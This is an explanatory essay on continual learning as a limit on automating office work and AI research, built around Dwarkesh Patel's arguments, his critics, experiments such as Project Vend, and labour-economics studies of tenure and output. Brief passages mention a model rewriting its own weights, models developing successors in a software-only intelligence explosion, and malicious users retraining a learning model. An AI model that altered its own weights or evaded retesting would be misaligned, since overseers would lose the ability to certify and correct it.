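# Continual learning and on-the-job adaptation as a limit on the automation of work and of AI research

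## What does it mean for a worker or an AI model to learn on the job?

Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge and skills from experience without losing old ones. People do this throughout their working lives. An accountant who joins a new firm, for example, needs a lot of explanation in the first week but very little by the end of the first year. By contrast, developers train the large language models (LLMs) behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude on enormous amounts of text, release them, and leave them unchanged until the next version. How much this difference matters for the economy became a point of dispute in June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gave it as his main reason for doubting that AI would soon replace most office workers.

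Much of that dispute concerns learning on the job, which means improving at a particular job by doing it and receiving feedback, by whatever mechanism. For example, a video editor learns on the job when she stops opening videos with a joke because her boss has cut three of them.

### Six months in the same post

Patel's test case is a video editor who, after six months, understands the channel, its audience and its owner's taste. Suppose a channel gives this job on the same day to both a woman who has edited videos elsewhere and an AI model that can cut footage, pick clips and write titles.

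The worker starts the job with a few years of experience, and the model starts with its training. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that normally stay fixed once it is in use. If the model can write a passable title for a cooking video, that is because training gave the weights values that make such titles likely. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and that training adjusts them little by little until the model produces the right output for a given input.

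Some of that training resembles practice, such as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks whose success a program can check automatically. The model might fill in the same kind of spreadsheet thousands of times and receive a reward whenever the totals are right. Suppliers now build environments where models practice using a web browser or making financial models in Excel, according to an essay by Patel reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Nobody builds an environment to teach a model the taste of a single channel's owner.

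The developer stops adjusting a model's weights at release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page in its developer documentation, states that each model name refers to one snapshot whose weights the company does not update, and that an improved version is released under a new name. The software around the model can still change, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly.

On Monday morning the owner briefs both editors, the woman and the model. The model's briefing goes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (pieces of words). The window also has to hold the transcripts, the model's own drafts and the owner's complaints about them. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of one million tokens for each of its four current models. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with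 300 book pages, and at that rate one million tokens is more than 2,000 pages.

By the afternoon both are doing better. After the owner has rewritten three of the model's titles, it writes the fourth in roughly the right tone. The model has improved through in-context learning, which draws on what is in the context window during one session and leaves the weights unchanged. Patel describes the same thing happening when he co-wrote essays with an LLM. Its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs and became good after he pasted in his own rewrite. Over a single afternoon, the model may do as well as the woman or better.

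At the end of the working day, the worker keeps what she has learned, but the model starts its next session with the same weights and an empty context window. Telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change its weights, as Transformer points out. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the model's situation to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and function normally from moment to moment but cannot form new memories.

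Keeping one session open for weeks does not solve this, because even a large window fills up. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces a long session with a shorter summary so that work can continue. A summary might keep the rule "no music under interviews" but drop the reason, which is that the owner's older viewers could not follow the speech. The model would then repeat the mistake in a new kind of video. Patel reports that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement the two had worked out together, because the summary left out the explanation for it.

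So the lessons have to be stored outside the session. People and programs write them to a file that the software loads at the start of each session, to a profile of the user, or to a database that the model can search. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 test of this approach by Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs, in which the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model had a note-keeping tool because the shop's full history would have overflowed its context window. An employee questioned the shop's 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of its customers. The model agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

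Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) credits the shop's later improvement to newer models, better tools and compulsory checks before any price quote, which the company likens to institutional memory. Most of that improvement came from people who studied the shop's failures and rebuilt the system around the model. The owner of the video channel could do the same, but he would be doing the learning himself.

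After six months, the woman has changed in ways that neither she nor her boss could fully list. The model still has the weights it started with, or has been replaced by a newer model that is more capable in general but has no experience of this channel. Everything learned on the job is in the notes. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes the same situation in large companies, where staff must repeatedly guide the models as though they were new employees. The start-up it profiles is selling a remedy, but Patel makes much the same complaint as a customer.

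### The narrow and the broad meaning

People in this debate disagree about whether the model with its file of notes has learned anything, often because they use "continual learning" in two senses.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines continual learning in the narrow sense, as updating a model's weights after release. This definition follows from an older research tradition, in which a neural network trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own kind of data, and has to master the new ones without getting worse at the earlier ones. Transformer also uses the narrow sense. It counts only weight updates as learning and treats a store of past chats as notes to look things up in.

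In the broad sense, continual learning is any lasting improvement from experience, however achieved. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) takes this line and defines it as growing more competent as the world changes, whether the update rewrites a prompt, adds to a memory or alters the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, puts both senses into one formula. Slightly simplified, it reads:

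(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures), e for the experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. Primes mark the values after the update. Learning in the narrow sense requires θ to change. If the weights are frozen, the left side becomes (θ, s′) because only the stored material changes. This still counts as learning in the broad sense if later work gets better.

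Testing that proviso requires a measure of learning, because a strong model can do well at a job without having learned anything from it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses the gain, which is the score of a system that keeps its experience minus the score of the same system when it starts afresh each time. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic labels, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. If a system needs 12 queries for a question when it starts afresh and 3 when it has kept its experience from earlier questions, its scores are 0.2 and 0.8, and the gain is 0.6. The measure applies wherever the system stores its experience.

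An experiment in *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) shows how a system can learn in the broad sense but not the narrow one. A model handled 97 simulated customer requests at a bank, with four attempts at each. The control version could search the bank's roughly 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. Another version wrote itself a short rule after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, do that", and could search its rules later. When the only feedback was whether the attempt had succeeded, the rule-writing version succeeded 1.6 times as often as the control. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. The model's weights were frozen throughout, so it learned nothing in the narrow sense, and without the file of rules its performance would return to where it started.

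The experiment repeated each request four times, so it mostly shows that the system handles a repeated problem better once it has the answer, whereas a good employee also applies lessons to new problems. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. Saving a lesson does not guarantee improvement, either. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, the programmer Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes a system that stored its experience and still failed the broad test. Claude saved a note after each failure and then repeated the failure, and one bug came back five times.

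Patel's complaint is about learning in the broad sense. He wants an editor that improves, and he rejects notes and summaries because he thinks they will not produce that improvement outside text-heavy work such as programming. Someone who replies that an agent with a good memory file gets better every week disagrees with him on that point, though both can accept that the weights never change.

### Why developers freeze the weights

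A model can be trained further after release. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model on a smaller, targeted set of data, is routine, and the channel's owner could in principle have a model fine-tuned on his last 200 videos. But developers avoid letting the weights of a model in use change with every conversation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives the usual interval between central updates as a few weeks or months.

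Money is part of the explanation, since updating a large model can cost millions of dollars, according to Inc. Russia. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls training all of a model's weights unrealistic for frequent updates. Giving each customer separate weights adds further expense, because providers keep prices down by running many users' requests through one shared set at once. A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, which takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. It works for small adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

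Sparse feedback makes all of this harder. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. An editor who drops a habit after one complaint is more sample-efficient than one who needs ten. In a comment on Patel's essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that current models are less sample-efficient than people and less reliable at judging whether their own work went well. He regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

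Training a network on something new can also make it lose earlier abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that researchers described in 1989. A model trained heavily on one channel's cooking videos might get worse at arithmetic. A network spreads what it has learned across weights that all its abilities share, so adjusting them for one purpose disturbs the others. The human brain appears to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old training material in with the new, but this makes training more expensive.

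The remaining reason is that test results apply only to the particular set of weights that was tested. Before release a model goes through benchmarks, safety reviews and deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and customers add their own checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that continual learning in deployment is limited mainly by the loss of this certification, not by computing time. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. If every user's feedback altered the weights, malicious users could also train the model to be racist. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users.

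Cheaper chips would reduce the cost, and better training methods may one day prevent the forgetting, but a model would still need retesting after its weights changed. Even a November 2026 preprint in which a model edited some of its own weights recommends that a person approve every altered version, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026).

### What depends on the answer

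An AI video editor that learned on the job would have an advantage over a human editor, because its developer could merge what thousands of copies had learned. Patel calls the possible result a broadly deployed intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress from copies learning in many jobs at once and pooling what they learn. A lesson from one video channel would then reach the copies working on every other channel and in other jobs, such as accounting.

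Others expect the decisive change to come from inside the AI companies. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers and engineers with little or no human labour, for instance by proposing a new training method, running the experiment and acting on the result. It could lead to a software-only intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress where each AI version develops a better successor without needing more hardware.

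The first question is whether AI models' inability to learn on the job blocks the automation of most jobs. The second is whether it also blocks the automation of AI research, which might otherwise give them that ability.

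## Why would models that do not learn from experience fail to replace most workers?

Patel has made his case in three essays, from June 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. None of them lays the argument out step by step, but together they rest on four premises:

1. Workers are valuable mainly because of what they learn on the job, and less because of raw intelligence.
2. Nobody can build that learning into a model in advance, because it differs between firms, between people and from one day to the next.
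3. Today's models lose what they pick up in a session, and users cannot make up for the loss with prompts, notes or fine-tuning.
4. No adequate remedy will arrive within the next few years.

He concludes that over those years models will take over many tasks but will not replace most of the people who do office work.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, today's models could not replace most office workers, no matter how long firms had to adopt them. Premise 4 extends this claim into the future, so someone who expects a remedy soon can reject premise 4 and still accept the other three.

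The argument works only if premise 1 means that most jobs cannot be done without learning from experience, which is a stronger claim than that such learning is useful. Patel grants that an LLM may start above the level of the average person on many tasks, and a worker who starts at a high level can be worth employing even if she never improves. A firm might keep a fast, cheap translator who never learns its house style, as long as somebody else corrects the style.

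### Transcripts, clips and the saxophone

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, June 2025) is mainly a defence of premise 3. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Patel later defined as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.) Patel reports spending more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast, to turn automatic transcripts into readable text and pick out passages worth posting as clips. These tasks are short and self-contained, with text as both input and output, so they ought to suit a language model. He rated the results five out of ten. A new assistant might also start at five, but Patel could tell her what he disliked and expect better work a month later. With the models he could only keep rewriting the instructions, and he still hired a person for the transcripts.

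A child normally learns the saxophone by blowing into it, hearing the result and adjusting. Patel compares this to a lesson in which the teacher sends each student away after the first mistake and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played a saxophone either. Although the notes improve, no student learns to play by reading them.

The saxophone comparison suits music better than office work. Playing the instrument depends on breath and lips, which are hard to describe in text, but an editing rule such as "cut the guest's false starts" fits in a sentence. Patel partly accepts this, since he expects written summaries to work best in software engineering, where much of the job is text. Even in software engineering, Claude Code undid an improvement after a summary left out the reason for it.

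Patel also rejects fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, because someone would have to design a practice environment for each part of the job. His human editors became very good without such environments, by noticing small details and thinking about what the audience enjoyed. A smarter model might turn a vague complaint into practice problems with checkable answers and train itself on them. Patel thinks this would be very hard to build and doubts that it would work across different kinds of tasks and feedback.

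Several critics dispute premise 3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls the complaint about lost style a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have taught the model his style by using the tools better. He adds that a hundred hours is little compared with the work someone could put in. *Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that written notes have worked poorly but predicts that they will improve along with the models. It gives the example of an irrelevant note in a model's memory, which Kimi K2.5, a recent model, always brought up and Claude ignored. Greenblatt, replying on Dwarkesh Podcast, agrees that learning on the job matters and that large-scale automation would need further progress. He disputes only the claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble the way people learn.

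Patel's own trials cannot settle this. They show what one user achieved with the models of early 2025, and a score of five out of ten can have causes other than a lack of learning. He mentions a second case in an interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). His friend Andy Matuschak wanted models to write good flashcards for memorising material. Matuschak put examples in the prompt, fine-tuned on examples and had the model look up relevant material, but the cards still did not satisfy him. This counts against Mowshowitz, because Matuschak made a considerable effort. It also complicates Patel's diagnosis. Fine-tuning is a way to make lessons last, so if it failed too, forgetting may not have been the main problem.

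### If progress stopped today

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes premise 2. Patel quotes him as saying on the podcast that, even if AI progress stopped entirely, people should expect white-collar tasks to be automated within five years, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is so easy to collect. On this view, a developer could gather many examples of accountants' work, train a model on them and sell the model to every firm. The model would not need to learn on the job because it would already be trained for the work.

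Patel replies that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data. Models would do many parts of a job "somewhat satisfactorily", but they could not act as employees because they would not build up context.

These two forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because Bricken's is about tasks and Patel's is about employment. If a model took over six of the ten tasks in a bookkeeper's job, a small firm would still need its one bookkeeper, while a large firm might keep four of its ten. The same automation could therefore eliminate few jobs or many, depending on how easily firms can divide the work differently. Patel does not say how he arrived at 25%, and his argument barely covers firms that reorganise, because he asks whether a model could fill a whole post.

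### Skills bought one at a time

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, discusses the money AI companies spend on environments where models practice using software such as Excel. People do not need a special training phase for every piece of software they might use. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

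Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that developers pay doctors and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and model answers. Millidge likens this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Patel sees the same pattern in robotics. With very little training, a person can steer today's robots by remote control to do useful work, so the hardware is good enough, but developers still have to collect data in a thousand different homes to teach a robot to fold laundry.

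The spending supports premise 3 only weakly, because a company that expected self-taught models in three years would still want to sell a model that handles Excel now. Developers may also hope that the spending will produce a general learner. Patel later described their plan as training on so many varied tasks that a general ability to solve problems emerges. He replies that nobody would need to teach a model PowerPoint for that purpose. For much the same reason, he finds it implausible that the environments are a step towards an automated AI researcher that would then solve the learning problem.

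Patel then considers the objection to premise 2 that, even if models could learn on the job, it would be cheaper to teach them a skill once, during training, than to have them learn it again at every firm. He agrees about browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to the company.

A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel agrees that they could, but thinks the researcher misunderstood the job. The classifier would have to suit the way that laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory would then need another one for its next small task.

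Training a classifier to make these judgements might not be worth the time. To use invented figures, suppose the biologist spends 20 minutes a week on them, or about 17 hours a year. She first labels 1,000 images at 30 seconds each, which takes about 8 hours, and then an engineer spends a 40-hour week building and checking the classifier. It would take nearly three years to save the 48 hours spent, and by then the laboratory may have changed its stain. A human assistant might learn to make the same judgements from only twenty examples.

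Most of the cost in this example is the engineer's time. If a coding agent did the engineering, only the labelling would remain, and the classifier would pay for itself in about six months. So cheaper programming weakens premise 2, at least for tasks with clear right answers, but it weakens it less for the rest of the biologist's work. Patel says that people do a hundred things a day that call for judgement and local knowledge, and that these vary from day to day even for the same person. Many of them come up too rarely to provide 1,000 examples.

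In the December essay, Patel treats learning on the job as necessary for replacing workers but perhaps not sufficient. He expects that by 2030 developers will have made significant progress on continual learning and that something else will still be missing. He admits that in 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. Because he has misjudged before which abilities matter most, there is some reason for caution about premise 1. He takes the small revenues of AI companies as evidence that the models still lack something, and dismisses slow adoption as an excuse.

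### Grindable as well as verifiable

By June 2026 Patel was answering a more ambitious objection to premise 2. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he describes what he takes to be the AI companies' main bet, which is that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce a model that can work through unfamiliar problems for weeks. Nobody would have to teach such a model a firm's habits in advance, because it would work them out once deployed, within its context window.

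Patel doubts that this training will reach most kinds of work. Models have improved much more slowly at operating a computer than at programming or mathematics, even though a program can easily check whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website or submitted a tax return. In 2025 he attributed this to long practice attempts and a shortage of training data. He now adds that a domain has to be grindable as well as verifiable. In a grindable domain, many copies of a model can attempt the same task in parallel, in a simulator that behaves identically each time and can be restarted.

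Programming meets both conditions. A developer can have a thousand agents each try to add the same feature to an identical copy of a software project. Tests show which attempts worked. Because every agent started from the same point, differences in outcome come from what the agents did, and training can strengthen the choices that led to success.

Success at **computer use** can be verified, but the tasks are hard to practise at scale. A thousand agents cannot repeat the same purchase on Amazon for practice, because the company would detect and block them. Developers can build replicas of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, but for now this takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress once models can program well enough to build faithful replicas themselves, so he considers the delay temporary.

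Court cases are harder to learn from, because a verdict may take months or years and nobody can hold the same trial again with one question changed. Suppose a certain line of questioning raises the chance of winning from 50% to 60%. To detect that reliably from verdicts alone, a learner would need about 400 comparable trials with the questioning and 400 without it. No lawyer has that many, but lawyers still improve, because they learn from a judge's impatience or a colleague's remark long before the verdict. Patel claims that models must also learn from such scarce and ambiguous information, because many fields have nothing better.

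Building a business is also hard to learn because the world changes during the attempt. A sales pitch that failed in spring may work in autumn because a competitor has raised its prices. The founder cannot reset the market and try again, or tell from a profit several years later which of a thousand decisions produced it. Patel notes that learning in such conditions is an open problem in reinforcement learning.

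Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gives a partial answer to the problem of delayed feedback in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, an interview in which Patel asks him how a system could learn from a start-up that pays off after ten years. Sutton describes a system that keeps a running estimate of how well things are going. When a chess program captures a piece, its estimated chance of winning rises, and the rise immediately reinforces the move. A founder who signs a first large customer can learn in the same way, without waiting for the company's sale. But the system also has to learn the estimate from experience, and a founder signs a first large customer only once.

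Grindability therefore explains why practice alone will not cover much of the economy. Skills acquired in grindable domains may still carry over to the others, and the AI companies are betting that they will. As evidence that they might not, Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models can get worse when they work with longer contexts than they trained on. Patel infers that practice on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It is weak support, because Amodei was talking about the length of text that a model can handle. Patel calls the matter an open empirical question.

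### What Patel now grants to long context

In July 2025 Patel said that a longer context window could not solve the problem on its own, according to TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025). In a standard model, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the window's length. Extending a window from 2 million to 1 billion tokens, a 500-fold increase, multiplies that computation by 250,000. He thought such an extension implausible without a breakthrough in model design.

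Patel's June 2026 essay is much more open to the idea. He says a new employee often takes six months to become productive, and if those six months fitted into a model's context window, the model might not need to update its weights. He now says that many innovations have lengthened the window and that model design does not seem to be the fundamental obstacle. He accepts that models learn efficiently within a session and are getting better at it. He suggests that by the end of 2027 a model may be able to work alongside someone for a full week in one session.

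Patel still rejects notes, repeating the saxophone comparison. He also still has two objections to long context. The first is the memory it needs. In his example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stores 320 kilobytes for each token it reads, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens. The second is that whatever a model learns in a session is lost to every other user unless it gets back into the weights. He says that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that this work does almost nothing to improve the model. He compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who has never been allowed to do an internship.

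In 2025 he said that a model could not become a good employee. His complaint about waste adds that the developer misses the chance to improve the model for everybody, which matters a great deal to the developer but very little to a firm that wants its invoices processed. If one affordable session could last as long as the job, the model might learn as much as an employee while its weights stayed frozen. Premise 3 would then be false for that job, even if nothing the model learned was used elsewhere. For now, the gap between a week and six months supports the premise.

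Premise 4 has also weakened. In August 2025 Amodei said that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reports. Patel wrote in June 2025 that he could hardly see how models would learn on the job within a few years. A year later he described how, by the end of 2027, a model might get a thumbs-up at the end of each week and train on what it had learned. He can still defend the premise by saying that early versions will fall well short of people, as he did in December. But the dispute is then about how well models must learn on the job before firms can use them in place of people.

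### Sutskever, Karpathy and Sutton

Three prominent researchers share some of Patel's doubts, but for different reasons. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning. In their interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever calls it important, but he thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second will have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are an extreme version of the first. He also describes a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings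 back the first while fixing the second.

If Sutskever is right, saving lessons would not be enough, because the model would draw too narrow a lesson from each correction. A video-editing model that stopped opening cooking videos with a joke might still open travel videos with one. He supports premises 1 and 2 more directly when he says that a human being is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines a superintelligence that would resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who learns to be a doctor or a programmer. Its release would include a period of trial and error on the job.

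Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, treats the lack of continual learning as one fault among several. When Patel asked him in October 2025 why firms could not employ AI agents as they would interns, he also listed too little intelligence, weak handling of images and other media, and poor computer use. He guessed that fixing all these faults would take about a decade. His view of learning is close to Patel's. He thinks that people turn the day's experience into lasting changes in the brain during sleep, and that LLMs have no equivalent. He suggests that each user might eventually have a small set of personal weights.

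Karpathy's view of particular jobs, however, casts doubt on premise 1. Call-centre workers do similar short tasks with a customer and a database, and need little knowledge of the wider firm. He expects AI to handle perhaps 80% of the volume there and pass the rest to people, who would each supervise several AI systems. If the calls were all alike, a centre with 100 staff would then need about 20, without any model learning on the job. He contrasts this with radiology, where the profession is still growing even though computer vision is very good at reading images. Radiologists also deal with patients and do many other tasks. Karpathy was cautious even about call centres, and said he would wait a year or two to see whether companies rehired people.

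Sutton's disagreement with the AI industry is the most fundamental. Patel introduces their interview by saying that Sutton thinks LLMs cannot learn on the job and that a new design will have to replace them. Sutton himself argues that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen when it acts. Such a system needs a goal, so that some actions turn out better than others, and he thinks LLMs have none. Patel objects that models trained on mathematics problems have the goal of solving them. Sutton answers that mathematics is computation, while facts about the world have to come from experience.

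Sutton nonetheless gives the clearest statement of premise 2. He argues, in what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything in advance. People become useful at work because they encounter their own small part of it, including their colleagues and what those colleagues like. He has since founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that all learning is continual and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

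Unlike Sutton, Patel does not write off LLMs. In reflections recorded after the interview and transcribed in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, he says that imitating people can give a model a base for learning from experience. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build the kind of successors Sutton wants. He compares LLMs to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but were not a dead end for civilisation.

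## How much of a worker's value comes from learning on the job?

Patel's first premise is that workers are valuable mainly because of what they learn on the job, a claim economists have studied for decades. In the 1960s, Gary Becker distinguished general skill, which raises a worker's output at any employer, from firm-specific skill, which raises it only at the present one. An accountant who changes firms still understands depreciation, but her knowledge of which of her old firm's clients pay late no longer helps her.

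People acquire much of this skill by working, as Kenneth Arrow explained in his 1962 work on learning by doing. He held that learning "can only take place through the attempt to solve a problem". Patel's argument holds only if learning by doing accounts for a large part of a worker's value and much of what people learn is specific to one firm.

### How output rises with time in a job

Economists often use wages to estimate how much workers learn, because few companies can measure what each employee produces. Windshield installation is an exception, since each installer works alone and the company can count the windshields. *Tenure and Output* (Shaw and Lazear, 2007) followed 1,225 new installers at Safelite, an American autoglass company, for up to 19 months. It compared each installer's output with their own output in earlier months, so the results don't simply reflect weaker workers leaving.

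One study of installers found that their output was 53% higher after a year than at the start. In one of its regressions, installers hired on hourly pay produced 42% less in their first month than they did a year later, and those hired on piece rates produced 36% less. These gaps imply rises of about 72% and 56%, so the 53% figure may be too low. Most of the gain came early, with the hourly hires producing about 76% of their later output in the second month, 85% in the third and 91% in the fourth.

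Some of this rise may come from greater effort, because new installers could see that colleagues who stayed earned more. Differences between individuals accounted for 55% of the variation among hourly workers and 63% among those on piece rates. These differences include earlier experience as well as talent, but they suggest that Patel may understate how much depends on whom a firm hires. Output also fell after the second year. Shaw and Lazear attribute this to boredom, which would not affect a model, though in the published version they call their evidence on the later years less reliable.

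The economist Andrew Weiss found a similar pattern among newly hired production workers, who improved a lot in their first few months but not noticeably after six months. The gain varies widely between jobs. Jovanovic (1995) describes a study from 1899 in which Morse code operators were four or five times as productive after ten months as in their first month.

Office work has no simple measure of output like the number of windshields installed, so Caplin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *How Worker Productivity and Wages Grow with Tenure and Experience*, surveyed managers and owners at 2,747 Danish firms. Respondents imagined hiring someone aged 35 or older, with no relevant experience, into the firm's most common occupation, and estimated how many years this person would need before more time at the firm brought no substantial gain.

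Firms answered one year for 48.5% of the jobs, three or four years for 27.4%, and five or more for 10.2%. The average was 2.9 years in occupations that require a high level of knowledge, 1.8 in office and customer service work, and 1.5 in unskilled manual work. Firms often gave very different answers for the same type of occupation. The survey accepted only whole years, so a job that people master in four months would count as one year.

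Caplin and colleagues combined these answers with wages to estimate how fast output grows. Their growth rates imply that a novice starts at about 89% of full output in a job that takes a year to learn, and at about 64% in one that takes five years or more. These starting levels may be too high, because they rest on the smallest gap between pay and output that fits the survey. Even so, they suggest that learning adds little to a worker's value in about half of the jobs and much more in the jobs that take longest to learn, which are more often the knowledge jobs Patel has in mind.

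### When a model that never improves is worth more

Whether a firm should prefer a worker who improves also depends on how long she stays and what she costs. In a made-up example, full output in a job is worth $100,000 a year. A new worker starts at 60% of full output and rises steadily to 100% over a year, while a model produces 80% from the first day and never improves.

The worker overtakes the model after six months, but by then she has produced less in total. The totals are equal at the end of the first year, when each has produced $80,000 worth of work, and after that she pulls ahead by $20,000 a year. More generally, if learning takes R years and the worker stays for T years, where T is at least R, her average output as a percentage of full output is

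100 − 20 × R/T

This is above 80 only if she stays longer than it took her to learn. In a job that takes three years to learn, a worker who leaves after two and a half years has produced less than the model would have.

Suppose also that the model costs $50,000 a year, with $10,000 going to computing and $40,000 to a colleague's time checking and correcting its work. The firm then keeps $30,000 a year. The table shows what it would keep if it employed people instead, at three levels of pay.

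| How long each worker stays | Average output | Pay of $50,000 | Pay of $60,000 | Pay of $70,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 1 year | 80% | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 years | 90% | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| 4 years | 95% | $45,000 | $35,000 | $25,000 |

At $50,000 the worker matches the model if she stays for a year, and at $60,000 if she stays for two. At $70,000 she would match it only if she stayed indefinitely. The table leaves out recruitment costs, which would favour the model further.

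At real turnover rates, a worker's average output is higher than in the top rows of the table. The online appendix by Caplin and colleagues gives yearly departure rates for Danish employees aged 35 to 54. About 24% of managers, 32% of office and customer service staff and 42% of unskilled manual workers leave in the first year, but the rates fall steadily for those who remain. At the rates for office and customer service staff, an average hire would stay about six years. If the job took a year to learn, as in the example, average output would be about 97%.

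The firm still bears a cost when workers leave early. At Safelite, hourly pay did not rise with experience over the first 19 months, although output rose steeply. Installers who left within six months had produced 37% less in their first month than those who stayed, but their starting pay was only 6% lower.

The cost of checking matters more than any of this. If the model needed no checking, it would leave the firm $70,000 a year, and a fully trained worker could match that only by accepting $30,000 in pay. So a model that never learns can be a better choice than even a permanent, expert employee. Learning on the job protects the worker only if going without the missing 20% is expensive. A firm can manage with 20% fewer product descriptions, but if the missing part is knowing which customer is about to leave, it may still need a person in the job.

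### Learning as a by-product of junior work

So far the worker's learning has not depended on what the model does. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, connect the two in a mathematical model of an economy. People start as workers, gain skill by performing tasks and later become managers. Technology performs the tasks that are easiest to automate, up to a cut-off τ\*, and workers perform the rest, up to the frontier f, which marks how many tasks exist. Workers' skill then grows at the rate

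ϕ = δ(f − τ\*)

Here δ sets how fast people learn from each task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each task people perform adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly growth of their skill. If technology performs 20 of 100 tasks, skill grows by 8% a year. If it takes over 40 more, growth falls to 4%.

Cheaper technology also helps managers create new tasks. If they created 40 new tasks, workers would be back at 8%. The effect of automation on learning therefore depends on whether technology takes over tasks faster than managers create them.

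The April 2026 version of the paper concludes that, where people learn quickly from their work, the same economy can settle into either limited automation with a lot of learning or extensive automation with little or no learning. A revision from that summer still finds several possible long-run states but puts more weight on the price of technology. As technology gets cheaper, learning at first increases because the frontier expands. Once technology is very cheap, it takes over so many tasks that learning collapses. At that point, even a planner who took the value of learning into account would automate everything.

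These results are theoretical and changed noticeably within a few months, so they are better evidence of a mechanism than of what will happen. The mechanism is plausible for professions such as law, where people review contracts for years before they advise clients. Technology in the modeled economy has a fixed ability at each task, much like an AI model with frozen weights. When it takes over contract review, junior lawyers no longer learn from that work, and the technology doesn't learn from it either.

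The table above may therefore undervalue a new worker, because it counts her output in her current job but not the value she might later add as a manager. If skills are useful throughout an industry, as Afrouzi and colleagues assume, a single firm has little reason to include that later value, because a competitor could hire her once she is trained.

### Which lessons need learning only once

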